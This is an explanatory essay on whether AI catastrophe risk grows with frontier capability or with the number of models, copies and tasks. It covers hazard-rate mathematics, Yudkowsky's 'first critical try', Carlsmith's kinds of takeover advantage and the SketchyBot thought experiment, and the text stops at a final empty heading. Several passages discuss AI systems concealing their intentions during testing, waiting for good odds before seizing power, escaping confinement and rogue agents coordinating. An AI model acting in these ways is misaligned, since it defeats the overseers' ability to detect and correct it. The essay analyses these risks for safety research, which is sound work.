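# Does the risk of AI catastrophe depend on how capable systems become or on how many are trained and run?

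## Hazard, trials and the capability frontier

Researchers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence use "AI catastrophe" to mean human extinction or something close to it in scale, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) collects several estimates of its probability. Experts surveyed in 2014 gave, on average, an 18 percent chance that machines able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe. The median respondent in a later survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk for the twenty-first century at about 10 percent.

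Such figures give the risk for a century or an invention, but they leave open what makes the risk accumulate. On one view, it accumulates as the capability frontier (the capability of the most capable AI system that exists at a given time) advances. Each advance adds risk, and running the same system more often adds little. On the other view, every new system, or every action a system takes, is another chance for a catastrophe to start, so risk grows with the number of systems or actions. The two views differ most about a world that stops building stronger models but keeps using the ones it has. The first implies that such a world is close to safe, while the second implies that its cumulative risk may keep growing.

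### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

Both views need a way to add up small risks, and reliability engineering provides one. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, traces the method to nineteenth-century insurers, who had to price cover for ships and lives. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of exposure that failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The handbook compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. A hazard rate of 2 percent in the tenth month means that, of the possible histories that reach that month without a failure, 2 percent have one during it.

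Cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard rate added up over all exposure. The probability that the failure happens at some point is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. The exponential comes in because chances of survival multiply. NIST's own example is a computer that needs two microprocessors: if they fail independently, the chance that the pair survives is the square of the chance that one does. Multiplying survival chances amounts to adding up their negative logarithms, and H is that sum. Take a hazard rate of 2 percent a month for three years. Then H is 36 × 0.02 = 0.72, and P is 1 − e^(−0.72), or 51 percent. Plain addition would have given 72 percent, which counts worlds that have already ended as if they could end again. For small values the correction hardly matters (an H of 0.02 gives a P of 1.98 percent), but H can pass 1 and keep rising while P only creeps towards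 certainty.

NIST's handbook uses "hazard rate" for things that fail once and drop out of the population, and "rate of occurrence of failures" for machines that are repaired and restarted. Extinction is the first kind of failure. Everyday AI incidents, such as an automated agent deleting a customer's files, are closer to the second, because they recur and people can count them. We therefore have data on incidents but none on extinction. This is a case of what the handbook calls the paradox of reliability analysis, in which the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to prove its reliability. A record with no catastrophes is compatible with a low hazard per month, per query or per advance in capability, so it can't be used by itself to determine which unit is right.

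### What can count as a trial

Mathematically, exposure can be measured either in time or in number of trials, where a trial is one occasion on which catastrophe could start. But "trial" can refer to several very different things.

A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers often make several variants from the result, so there are more models than training runs. A copy is one running instance of a model. Since duplicating the weights costs almost nothing, the number of copies depends on how many chips are available to run them. A deployment puts a model into a setting with its own users and permissions, such as a consumer app or a company's internal network. A query is a single request to a model, and a task that takes an agent an afternoon may involve hundreds. Months of operation accumulate at the same rate regardless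 of what anyone does.

These quantities can change almost independently. A developer might complete two training runs a year, release three models from each, and keep 100,000 copies running, each handling 500 tasks a day. One year would then contain 2 training runs, 6 models, 100,000 copies, 12 months and about 18 billion tasks. If the developer bought ten times as many chips for running models, copies and tasks would increase tenfold while training runs stayed at two. If fifty other companies instead started training their own models, the number of training runs would multiply, but the total number of tasks worldwide might barely change. An estimate of "risk per trial" could therefore be wrong by a factor of billions if it is unclear what counts as a trial.

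The right way to count trials depends on how the catastrophe would begin. If the concern is that training will occasionally produce a model with hostile aims, each training run is a trial. If it is a rare disastrous response to an unusual request, each query is a trial. For theft of the weights, the right unit is probably months, since a thief can try at any time.

Researchers have begun to estimate hazards per action for AI agents, though only for harmless events. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes two studies that did so from tens of thousands of agent runs. In both, the event was the first time an agent claimed a reward too early in a test of delayed gratification. The hazard is the probability that the event occurs at a given step, given that it has not occurred earlier. The paper argues that extending the method to several competing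 kinds of bad ending would take little new statistics. The obstacle is that evaluations seldom record what happened on each attempt. These studies do not estimate a hazard rate for catastrophe, but they show that a count-based hazard can be measured when the event is common enough.

### Ten steps and a million tasks

The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose the frontier rises in ten steps over some period, and each step carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.6 percent.

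Now suppose the danger comes from using AI systems. Over the same period, they carry out a million tasks, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is one, so H is 1 and P is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent.

If people doubled their use of the systems without anyone building a new model, the first calculation would still give 9.6 percent, because it doesn't include the number of tasks. In the second, H would rise to 2 and P would rise from 63 to 86 percent. If capability instead advanced two more steps while use stayed at a million tasks, the first figure would rise to 11.4 percent and the second would stay at 63 percent, unless the newer models were also more dangerous per task.

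The sizes of these numbers don't support either view. At one in a billion per task, the same million tasks would carry a risk of only 0.1 percent. The units are also partly a matter of convention. Dividing the same rise in capability into twenty steps would give each step a risk of about half a percent, and counting one long task as a thousand separate actions would reduce the risk per trial correspondingly. The total risk must be the same however we divide it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, avoids this problem on the capability side by stating risk per unit of capability gained, so no one has to choose a step size.

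### One formula for both views

Both calculations are special cases of a single sum:

H = Σ [ s(c) + N·p(c) ]

The sum runs over successive generations of models. For each generation, c is its capability, s(c) is the hazard of the step up to that level, N is the number of trials at that level, and p(c) is the hazard per trial. Small probabilities can be used directly as hazards, but large ones need converting first. For example, a step with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to H.

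The first term is capability-indexed hazard, which accumulates as the frontier advances and barely changes with more trials at the same capability level. The second is count-indexed hazard, which accumulates with the number of trials. A fuller version would have a separate N·p for each kind of trial, since a copy of a model and a query to it may not be equally dangerous.

It would be a mistake to read the count-indexed view as saying that capability is irrelevant. Nobody supposes that a million requests to a spelling checker are as dangerous as a million to an agent that can write software and move money. The hazard per trial can climb steeply with capability, as in these invented figures:

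| Model generation | Step hazard s | Tasks N | Hazard per task p | N·p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

The steps contribute 0.03 in all and the tasks 0.111, so H is 0.141 and P is 13 percent. Nine tenths of the hazard from tasks falls in the third generation, but this concentration at the frontier does not show that only capability matters. Changing N while holding capability fixed distinguishes the views. If people give the third generation ten million tasks instead of one million, its last entry becomes 1.0 and the overall probability rises to 65 percent. If the same 0.1 had come from the step into the third generation, the nine million additional tasks would have added nothing.

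The disagreement is about whether the number of tasks, N, or the hazard per task, p, dominates, and perhaps more deeply about whether the two should be multiplied at all. Multiplying them assumes that the millionth task is as hazardous as the first, even after 999,999 have finished safely. NIST's rule for multiplying survival chances likewise requires the components to be independent. Copies of one model share their weights, so they may fail or succeed together. If they do, a long run without incident is evidence that the next task is safe too, and total risk grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

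### State risk and step risk

The older terms "state risk" and "step risk" partly overlap with these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two in *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, credits him with the distinction but notes that the philosopher Nick Beckstead had touched on it in 2013. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) points out that Bostrom's "step risk" is the same as "transition risk" in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

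A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing into a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. Anders Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), drew both as curves showing humanity's chance of surviving to each date. On a logarithmic scale, a constant state risk is a straight line whose downward slope is the hazard rate. A step risk is an "impulse of hazard", a sudden vertical drop. The timing of the drop does not affect the chance of surviving to a later date, provided that neither its depth nor the slope afterwards depends on when it happens.

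Writers on existential risk have usually treated AI as a step risk. McAleese argues that soon after the first superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) appears, it will either have caused a catastrophe or be safe and powerful enough to prevent later ones, so the risk spikes once and then stops growing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, where the patient must choose between a small daily risk that accumulates and a much larger one on the operating table. The disease stands for everything else that kills people. Both accounts assume one decisive event. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a continuous and distributed process of advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to carry over. Perhaps they do for the choice of when to launch, but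 the concession matters a great deal for the question of what risk accumulates with, because if a launch consists of thousands of deployments, the risk may depend on how many there are.

Newer models put both kinds of risk inside AI development itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard rate at any moment has the form

h(F) + k(F) × (rate at which F rises)

with F for frontier capability and with safety knowledge scaling the whole expression down. The first part is state hazard, from having systems of that capability in operation. The second is step hazard, from moving to a higher level. With safety knowledge held fixed, developers who advance at half the speed spend twice as long at each level and collect twice the state hazard, whereas their step hazard comes out the same: half the rate for twice the time. Both this paper and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier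 Compute* start from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over the period of fastest progress, which is an H of 1.39, and assign half of it to each kind. Either half alone would mean a 50 percent chance. The even split is an assumption that the models need in order to run, and nobody has measured it.

Step hazard in these models corresponds to s(c) in the sum above. State hazard, as the models define it, is a rate per month that depends on capability and includes no count of copies or tasks, so it differs from N·p(c). Discussions of pausing AI often conflate the two because more time at a capability level usually brings more trials at that level.

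Suppose the frontier stands still for a year, each task carries a one-in-a-billion hazard, and people initially run ten million tasks a month. If use stays level, they run 120 million tasks over the year, and the risk from them is 11 percent. If use doubles every three months, they run 450 million, and the risk is 36 percent. A state hazard that depends on capability alone would be the same in both cases, because each involves twelve months at that level of capability. The chance that someone steals a model's weights, by contrast, may grow each month even while its copies sit idle, and running no tasks would not reduce that hazard.

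## The case that one capability threshold decides the risk

The number of tasks does not affect the risk if the hazard per task is zero below some level of capability and so high above it that the first few tasks settle the outcome. Even a billion tasks below that threshold would add no risk, and after the first few tasks above it, further tasks would make no difference. All the risk would come from a single event, the frontier crossing the threshold. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence.

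### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly able as people, will kill everyone. His central argument concerns alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system with a dangerous level of intelligence, he argues, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone and leave no one to try again.

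On this view, a system is dangerous because of what it could do if it chose. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that could design molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients. Another could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. None of the examples depends on how often people use the system. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A writer for Lawfare observed that they were worried about a future system "smarter than humanity collectively", not any existing one.

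Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly. Yudkowsky thinks that people with unlimited retries would work out alignment within a century, so most of the danger comes from having no retries. He thinks failure on the critical try is close to certain with present methods. He would accept a powerful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, but doubts that developers are on course for even a significant chance that anyone survives. In the sum from the previous section, this is one very large step hazard. For example, a 95 percent chance of catastrophe at the threshold adds 3.0 to H, whereas ten earlier steps at 1 percent each add only 0.1 in total.

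Even this argument depends partly on how many developers reach the threshold. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He therefore thinks one aligned system is not enough unless someone uses it to stop the other developers.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), restated the argument through historical cases. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect an ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to undo the mistake. A decade later NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of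 weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced that sequence. France built the Maginot Line from the lessons of the First World War and fell in 1940 to an attack through the Ardennes forest. In each case people had prepared seriously and had a plan for errors, but the plan could not repair the error that occurred.

These are good examples of irreversible failures, but weaker evidence that such failures come on the first attempt. Viking 1 had been working on Mars for six years when it received the fatal update, and Yudkowsky himself notes that reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for many years before one exploded. Both look more like cases where the risk builds up with the number of operations. The number of trials stops mattering only if failure is early as well as irreversible. The Mars Observer fits better, because the mission's survival depended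 on a single engine restart.

### Why safe results below the threshold may not carry over

Developers will have run weaker systems many millions of times before any system reaches the threshold. Yudkowsky accepts that they can learn many things from those runs, but he objects that the runs happen under the wrong conditions. Training works by letting a system act, scoring what it does and adjusting it, which is impossible when the action kills the people doing the scoring. All alignment training therefore has to take place where failure is survivable, and its results have to hold when a failure would be fatal.

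A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, so it may have problems that the weaker one never showed or that developers seemed to have fixed. Some problems may appear only when the stakes are real. For example, a system that would replace its operators if it could has no reason to try until it sees a way to succeed.

Deception makes this worse, since a system may learn to behave well because people are watching. MIRI's list includes a rough calculation of the effect. If we know nothing about the order in which the alignment problems of superintelligence will emerge, and guess that deliberate deception is about the middle one, then half of the problems will first appear in systems that already have a motive and the ability to hide them. The figure of one half comes entirely from the guess, but whatever the true share, ordinary testing could miss any problem that emerges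 after deception.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The same person, no cleverer than before, could repay the ten dollars and steal the billion. Lending ten dollars another thousand times would not help much, because each loan tests the same thing. Similarly, running more trials below the capability threshold does not make them any more like a trial above it.

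How much deployment conditions differ from test conditions is a matter of degree. Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, pointed out in an exchange with Yudkowsky that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions are harmless if the differences don't affect the machine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development who expects catastrophe on the present course, similarly conceded in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay that the eleventh flight of an identical space capsule, with different astronauts, is barely a "first try". He thinks AI is worse than rocketry because a rocket does not try to work out whether it is in a test. A capable AI system may, and it could then behave differently once its output mattered.

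### One agent or many

Most writers place the threshold at the point where AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished four situations that fit this description.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen | Part played by the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
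| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over, without help from other AI agents | None, if the agent is a single running system |
| Coordination | A set of agents able to plan together all choose to take over | More agents can hold more power between them |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power within a short period, without planning together | More agents can overwhelm the human response |
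| Long-term correlation | The same, spread over a long period | More agents matter if people are slow to contain each one |

Only a unilateral advantage can depend purely on how capable a single system is, and even that depends on what counts as an agent. Carlsmith counts copies of the same weights as one agent if they are working towards the same outcome in the world, so his "one agent" could be 100,000 copies. He counts copies that each look after their own interests as separate agents.

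The correlation cases depend on how many agents are running. Suppose people can cope with nine rogue agents at once but not ten, and each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of going rogue. If there are 1,000 agents and containing a rogue one takes a week, the average number at large is about 0.25, and the chance of ten at once is negligible. With 100,000 agents of the same capability, the average is about 23, and there are nearly always more than people can handle. Slow containment has a similar effect. If there are 1,000 agents and containing a rogue one takes six months, the average is six, and the chance that ten or more are at large at any given moment is about 8 percent.

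Assuming that the agents would choose independently is optimistic. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster could give many agents a reason to grab power at the same time, without any communication between them. Seeing one agent try could also prompt others to act, either in the hope of sharing the gains or because they expect people to tighten security afterwards. But all three group cases require many agents to choose badly, whereas a unilateral takeover requires only one. Adding agents makes the group more powerful, but some of them might refuse to take part or might report the others.

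Carlsmith thinks the world should try to ensure that no single agent ever has a unilateral advantage. But it may take superintelligent defenders to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI system to supervise an assistant whose work nobody can follow. If so, people would prevent any one agent from being able to take over by relying on a group of agents that could take over together. Carlsmith thinks this is likely but not inevitable. Simpler tools whose behaviour people can verify might do some of the defending, and agents with no private channel between them might be unable to coordinate. To the extent that the strategy works, it replaces a danger that depends on one system's capability with one that also depends on how many systems there are and how they are connected.

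Yudkowsky doubts that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. If the arrangement failed, everyone would die, so people would have to get it right the first time. He also expects superintelligent agents to bargain with each other and to have no reason to include humans. The bargaining argument may be correct, but it rests on what a group of systems would do together rather than on what any one of them could do alone.

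### How much earlier tries can teach

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the best-known objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's original list. Readers quoted it again in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and Christiano expects a great deal of useful trial and error before that try.

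Yudkowsky answers that he never held the second claim. He says NASA learned from its earlier probes, and the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge, but NASA still had not learned enough. This clarifies the logic but does not settle the main disagreement. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, replied that the open question is quantitative. He thinks each level of capability has some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can lower it substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how much time people have with those systems and how closely they resemble the next ones.

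We can't get that number from historical analogies. Some complex projects failed, like Mars Observer, but others succeeded, like the Moon landing, which Carlsmith says worked the first time because engineers had learned enough in settings where less was at stake. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, complained that the book dwells on accidents with reactors and spacecraft and never mentions the ones that worked. Yudkowsky could reply that engineers understood those machines far better than anyone understands a modern AI system. That is a good reason to expect a lower success rate than NASA's, but we still don't know how much lower.

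Other critics doubt that there will be a single critical moment. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can adapt their safeguards incrementally as their models change. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. He reasons that new models need too much capital, improve too slowly during training and have so far arrived too smoothly to pull ahead suddenly. These reasons have much less force against a coordination or correlation advantage, which could build up across an economy of ordinary, gradually improving systems.

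Barak describes progress as a series of deployed models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Since there is no single "Game Day", he expects misaligned behaviour to cause visible accidents of increasing size long before it could kill everyone. People might ignore the accidents, but only by missing many chances to respond. Yudkowsky replied: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." His essay illustrates the point with the German army, which crossed into France one battalion at a time. France could watch this happen but could not rebuild its fortifications between battalions.

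The two positions are closer than they sound, because gradual progress guarantees intermediate models but not visible failures for people to learn from. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's review described how failures might stay hidden. Suppose systems above some capability level X can reliably conceal their intentions, and systems at a much higher level Y can take over. Researchers can then study scheming only in models below X, however many models lie between X and Y. Little is lost if X falls at the fifth generation and Y at the sixth, but if Y comes at the fifteenth, the good behaviour of the nine generations in between is nearly worthless as evidence. Slow progress lengthens that stretch, but it also gives researchers more time to find a way to see through the concealment.

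Kokotajlo accepts the argument about critical tries but drops the assumption that there is only one. He expects AI systems to design their successors, and each generation could produce a misaligned one. If two generations each have an independent one-in-three chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)², or 56 percent. He also describes two ways to avoid a critical try. Very realistic tests can make the real situation less new, and layers of monitoring can keep a failure from being fatal.

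If there are several critical tries, the risk depends on how quickly the tries become safer. Both Kokotajlo and Marks expect the series to end once AI systems can reliably align their own successors. If it never ended, the total risk would approach certainty unless the chance of catastrophe on each try fell fast enough for the chances to have a finite sum. Suppose the chance on the nth try is 0.1 divided by n. A thousand tries then carry a 53 percent risk, and the total keeps rising towards certainty. If the chance is 0.1 divided by n squared, the total risk never exceeds about 16 percent.

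### A step or a slope

Whether use matters at a given level comes down to the shape of p(c), the hazard per task at capability c. Take five generations of models and two possible shapes. On the step curve, the hazard is zero for the first four generations and one in 100 for the fifth. On the gradual curve, it starts at one in a trillion and rises tenfold each generation, to one in 100 million for the fifth. If tasks are independent, the chances of catastrophe are:

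| | 1 million tasks per generation | 100 million tasks per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Step curve, first four generations | 0 | 0 |
| Step curve, all five | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Gradual curve, first four generations | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradual curve, all five | 1.1% | 67% |

On the step curve, a hundredfold change in use has no visible effect on the risk on either side of the threshold. Even if people gave the fifth generation only 1,000 tasks, H would be 10 and the risk above 99.99 percent. On the gradual curve, the same increase in use turns a small risk into a probable catastrophe, and four generations used heavily are about ten times as risky as five used lightly.

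There is a simple exchange rate between use and capability. If the hazard per task grows by a factor r with each generation, then multiplying the number of tasks by m raises the hazard as much as moving up g generations would, where

g = log m / log r

| Growth in hazard per task, each generation | Ten times the tasks equals | A thousand times the tasks equals |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 generation | 3 generations |
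| 1,000-fold | 1/3 of a generation | 1 generation |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1/6 of a generation | 1/2 of a generation |
| True step | nothing | nothing |

A threshold is the limiting case of risk that rises very steeply with capability. Someone who thinks the hazard per task grows a millionfold with each generation of models can ignore most changes in use, even without believing in an exact threshold. If the hazard grows only tenfold, ignoring use would be a serious mistake, because the number of tasks can easily grow a thousandfold within a generation or two.

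The ability to take over almost certainly increases gradually. Carlsmith notes that any attempt would succeed only with some probability, so there may be no first system with a decisive strategic advantage, just a succession of systems with better and better odds. But the hazard per task is the chance that a system attempts a takeover multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the chance of an attempt can change abruptly even when the chance of success changes gradually.

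Suppose misaligned systems attempted a takeover whenever they saw an opening, however poor the odds. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, people would see an average of 99 failures before one succeeded, which would be ample warning, and the hazard would rise gradually with the systems' ability. If the systems instead waited until their odds reached 95 percent, the hazard would be zero until then and would jump even if their ability had improved smoothly, much as Yudkowsky describes. The first attempt anyone saw would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding.

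If a system waits, however, its developer may replace it with a more capable model that has different goals. That gives the system a reason to act early, even at poor odds, unless it would be just as content for its successor to take over. Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with later models and lie in wait for one of them to act. He expects the tendency to pursue hidden goals to change continuously from one model to the next, and to become visible well before superintelligence.

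## Why many copies of one model are not independent trials

Most of the calculations so far have treated each task as an independent trial. Copies of one model share their weights, so this assumption can overstate the total risk many times over.

### SketchyBot

A thought experiment from an online discussion of AI risk shows how people come to treat runs of one model as independent trials by mistake. A researcher imagined SketchyBot, an AI system with a 5 percent chance of destroying the world if one copy runs for a month. The researcher argued that running it for five years would almost certainly be fatal, because the chance of surviving all 60 months is 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent, which leaves a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. The researcher also made a similar argument about running many copies at once, but later withdrew both arguments, surprised that nobody had objected.

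"A 5 percent chance" can describe two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when you know how something works, such as the next toss of a coin you know to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing how the thing works, such as whether the coin is fair or lands heads three times in four. If SketchyBot has an independent 5 percent chance of destroying the world each month, the risk compounds. But the figure could instead mean there is a 5 percent chance that SketchyBot is a system that destroys the world on its first day, and a 95 percent chance that it never will. In that case, surviving the first day would show that SketchyBot is safe, and running it for five years or running a thousand copies carries the same 5 percent risk as running one copy for a day.

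Other participants in the discussion pointed out that even a purely random risk need not accumulate. Chance might determine whether a system's values are aligned only once, when someone first switches it on. A participant who maintained computer systems for a living described a milder version. New hardware and new code mostly fail soon after launch, so the risk starts high and falls towards a small constant rate. That rate can still matter when many copies run. If the launch carries a 5 percent risk and the constant rate is 0.01 percent a month, the five-year risk for one system is about 5.6 percent, nearly all of it from the launch. The constant rate would take more than 40 years to add as much risk as the launch did. With 10,000 copies, each running that small risk independently, it would take less than two days.

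Risk can also compound when the uncertainty comes only from ignorance. A deterministic, well-meaning system might give a disastrous answer to 1 percent of all possible questions. If nobody knows which questions those are, each new question carries a roughly independent chance of disaster. Whether risk compounds therefore depends on whether the trials are independent, and labeling the uncertainty "epistemic" or "aleatory" doesn't settle that. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that discussions of machine learning use the two terms incoherently, because researchers want to distinguish more quantities than two categories can hold. A more practical test is whether learning the outcome of one trial would change your estimate for the next.

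SketchyBot's inventor still gave a lot of weight to the possibility that a system is harmless by default but has a roughly constant risk, for every second it runs, of escaping confinement, reaching some dangerous insight or developing an internal process with goals of its own. So the inventor did not conclude that long operation is safe. Another participant suggested estimating the chance that such a system ever becomes dangerous, since people have better intuitions about that than about a risk per second. The inventor replied that the rate still matters, because people may want to run a system only briefly, and because they have time to prepare if most of the risk lies far in the future.

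### Averaging over an unknown hazard

Let p be the chance that one trial ends in catastrophe, where a trial is one copy running for one month. If we knew p, and only luck distinguished one trial from another, the probability of surviving n trials would be (1 − p)^n. Since nobody knows p, we have to work out (1 − p)^n for each value that p might have, and average the results with more weight on the likelier values. The probability of survival is then

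S(n) = E[(1 − p)^n]

where E stands for the weighted average. The original SketchyBot calculation used (1 − E[p])^n, which averages first and compounds afterwards. The two agree for a single trial, but for two trials

E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − E[p])² + Var(p)

where Var(p), the variance, measures how widely the possible values of p spread around their mean. Variance is never negative, so for a given mean, uncertainty about p can only raise the chance of surviving both trials. The same holds for any larger number, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p (the general rule is called Jensen's inequality).

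An average p of 5 percent can therefore mean very different risks over five years. If p is exactly 5 percent, the risk is 95 percent. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent, the risk is 50 percent, because a catastrophe is impossible in the first case and almost certain in the second. If p has a 5 percent chance of being 100 percent and is otherwise 0, the risk is 5 percent.

Statisticians often describe an unknown probability p with a beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean, a larger a + b concentrates the distribution more tightly around it. Beta(0.05, 0.95) has a mean of 5 percent but is very spread out, with about an even chance that p is below one in a million and a 3.7 percent chance that p is above one half. Someone with these beliefs thinks SketchyBot is probably almost harmless but could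 end the world within a month or two.

With a beta distribution, the average chance of survival is a product with one factor per trial:

S(n) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

For Beta(0.05, 0.95), this is 0.95/1 × 1.95/2 × 2.95/3 × … × 59.95/60. The product is 0.79, so the five-year risk is 21 percent.

We can also express the result as the number of independent trials that would carry the same total risk (the "equivalent independent trials"). This number is ln S(n) / ln(1 − E[p]), which here is ln 0.79 / ln 0.95, or about 4.6. Sixty months of SketchyBot are therefore as dangerous as about 4.6 independent months with a 5 percent risk each. The table repeats this calculation for other beliefs with a mean of 5 percent. The correlation is between the outcomes of any two trials, and for a beta distribution it equals 1/(a + b + 1).

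| Belief about p | Correlation between trials | Risk over 60 months | Equivalent independent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 percent | 0 | 95% | 60 |
| Beta(5, 95) | 0.01 | 91% | 47 |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 0.09 | 63% | 20 |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 0.5 | 21% | 4.6 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.09, which would be hard to detect in a small sample, reduces the number of equivalent independent trials by two thirds. When the correlation is 0.5, adding copies raises the risk slowly. Over five years, the risk is 30 percent with ten copies, 37 percent with a hundred and 44 percent with a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.2 equivalent independent months. SketchyBot would have to run for about 6 × 10^25 copy-months to reach the 95 percent risk in the original argument.

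These percentages follow from the assumed distributions, which nobody has the data to choose between. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk, so experts' probabilities for it are often best guesses. A guess of 5 percent for one month is not enough to calculate the risk over sixty months. The forecaster would also have to estimate how likely a model that had destroyed one world would be to destroy a second. An estimate of about 6 percent corresponds to Beta(5, 95), which gives a five-year risk of 91 percent, while an estimate of about 53 percent corresponds to Beta(0.05, 0.95), which gives 21 percent.

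### The hazard among survivors

Each factor in the product above is the chance of getting through one more trial after surviving all the earlier ones. After n quiet trials, the chance of surviving the next is (b + n)/(a + b + n). The hazard rate is whatever remains:

a/(a + b + n)

For Beta(0.05, 0.95), the hazard is 5 percent in the first month, 2.5 percent in the second and 0.38 percent in the thirteenth. By month 61 it is 0.05/61, or about 0.08 percent. More than two thirds of the five-year risk falls in the first year.

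SketchyBot is no safer in month 61 than in month 1, because p has not changed. But if p were high, the world would probably have ended by now, so the survivors can infer that p is probably low. If they already knew that p was exactly 5 percent, they would learn nothing about it from surviving, and their estimate of the monthly risk would be the same in month 61 as in month 1.

Demographers use the same idea to study death rates. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* examines a model in which a person's hazard at age x is z × h₀(x), where h₀(x) is a baseline common to everyone and z is the person's "frailty", a fixed multiplier that nobody can observe directly. Frail people tend to die earlier, so the survivors are more robust on average. Death rates rise exponentially through most of adult life, but the model predicts that they fall below the exponential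 curve at the oldest ages. Most studies find this slowdown, according to *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration*, though attempts to detect it in real data sometimes fail.

People live to different ages partly because some are frailer than others, but *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* points out that lifespans would vary by luck even if everyone faced the same death rates. This luck corresponds to SketchyBot's monthly roll of the dice, and frailty corresponds to the unknown p. The comparison is limited because demographers can estimate how much frailty varies from records of many deaths, while we observe only one of the possible worlds that make up SketchyBot's "population".

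Copies of a model may not be perfectly alike. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* reports that even genetically identical laboratory animals in controlled housing form groups that age in distinct ways. Similarly, two copies with the same weights can have different instructions, tools and users, and the variety of queries they receive makes their failures more independent than their weights alone would suggest.

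Running copies in parallel also changes when the risk arrives. In this model, sixty copies running for one month carry the same 21 percent risk as one copy running for sixty months, but all of it falls in that one month. A developer who starts with one copy faces a 5 percent risk in the first month and can then decide whether to go on. A slow rollout has this advantage even if the developer eventually runs as many copies for as long.

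### Shared faults and failed backups

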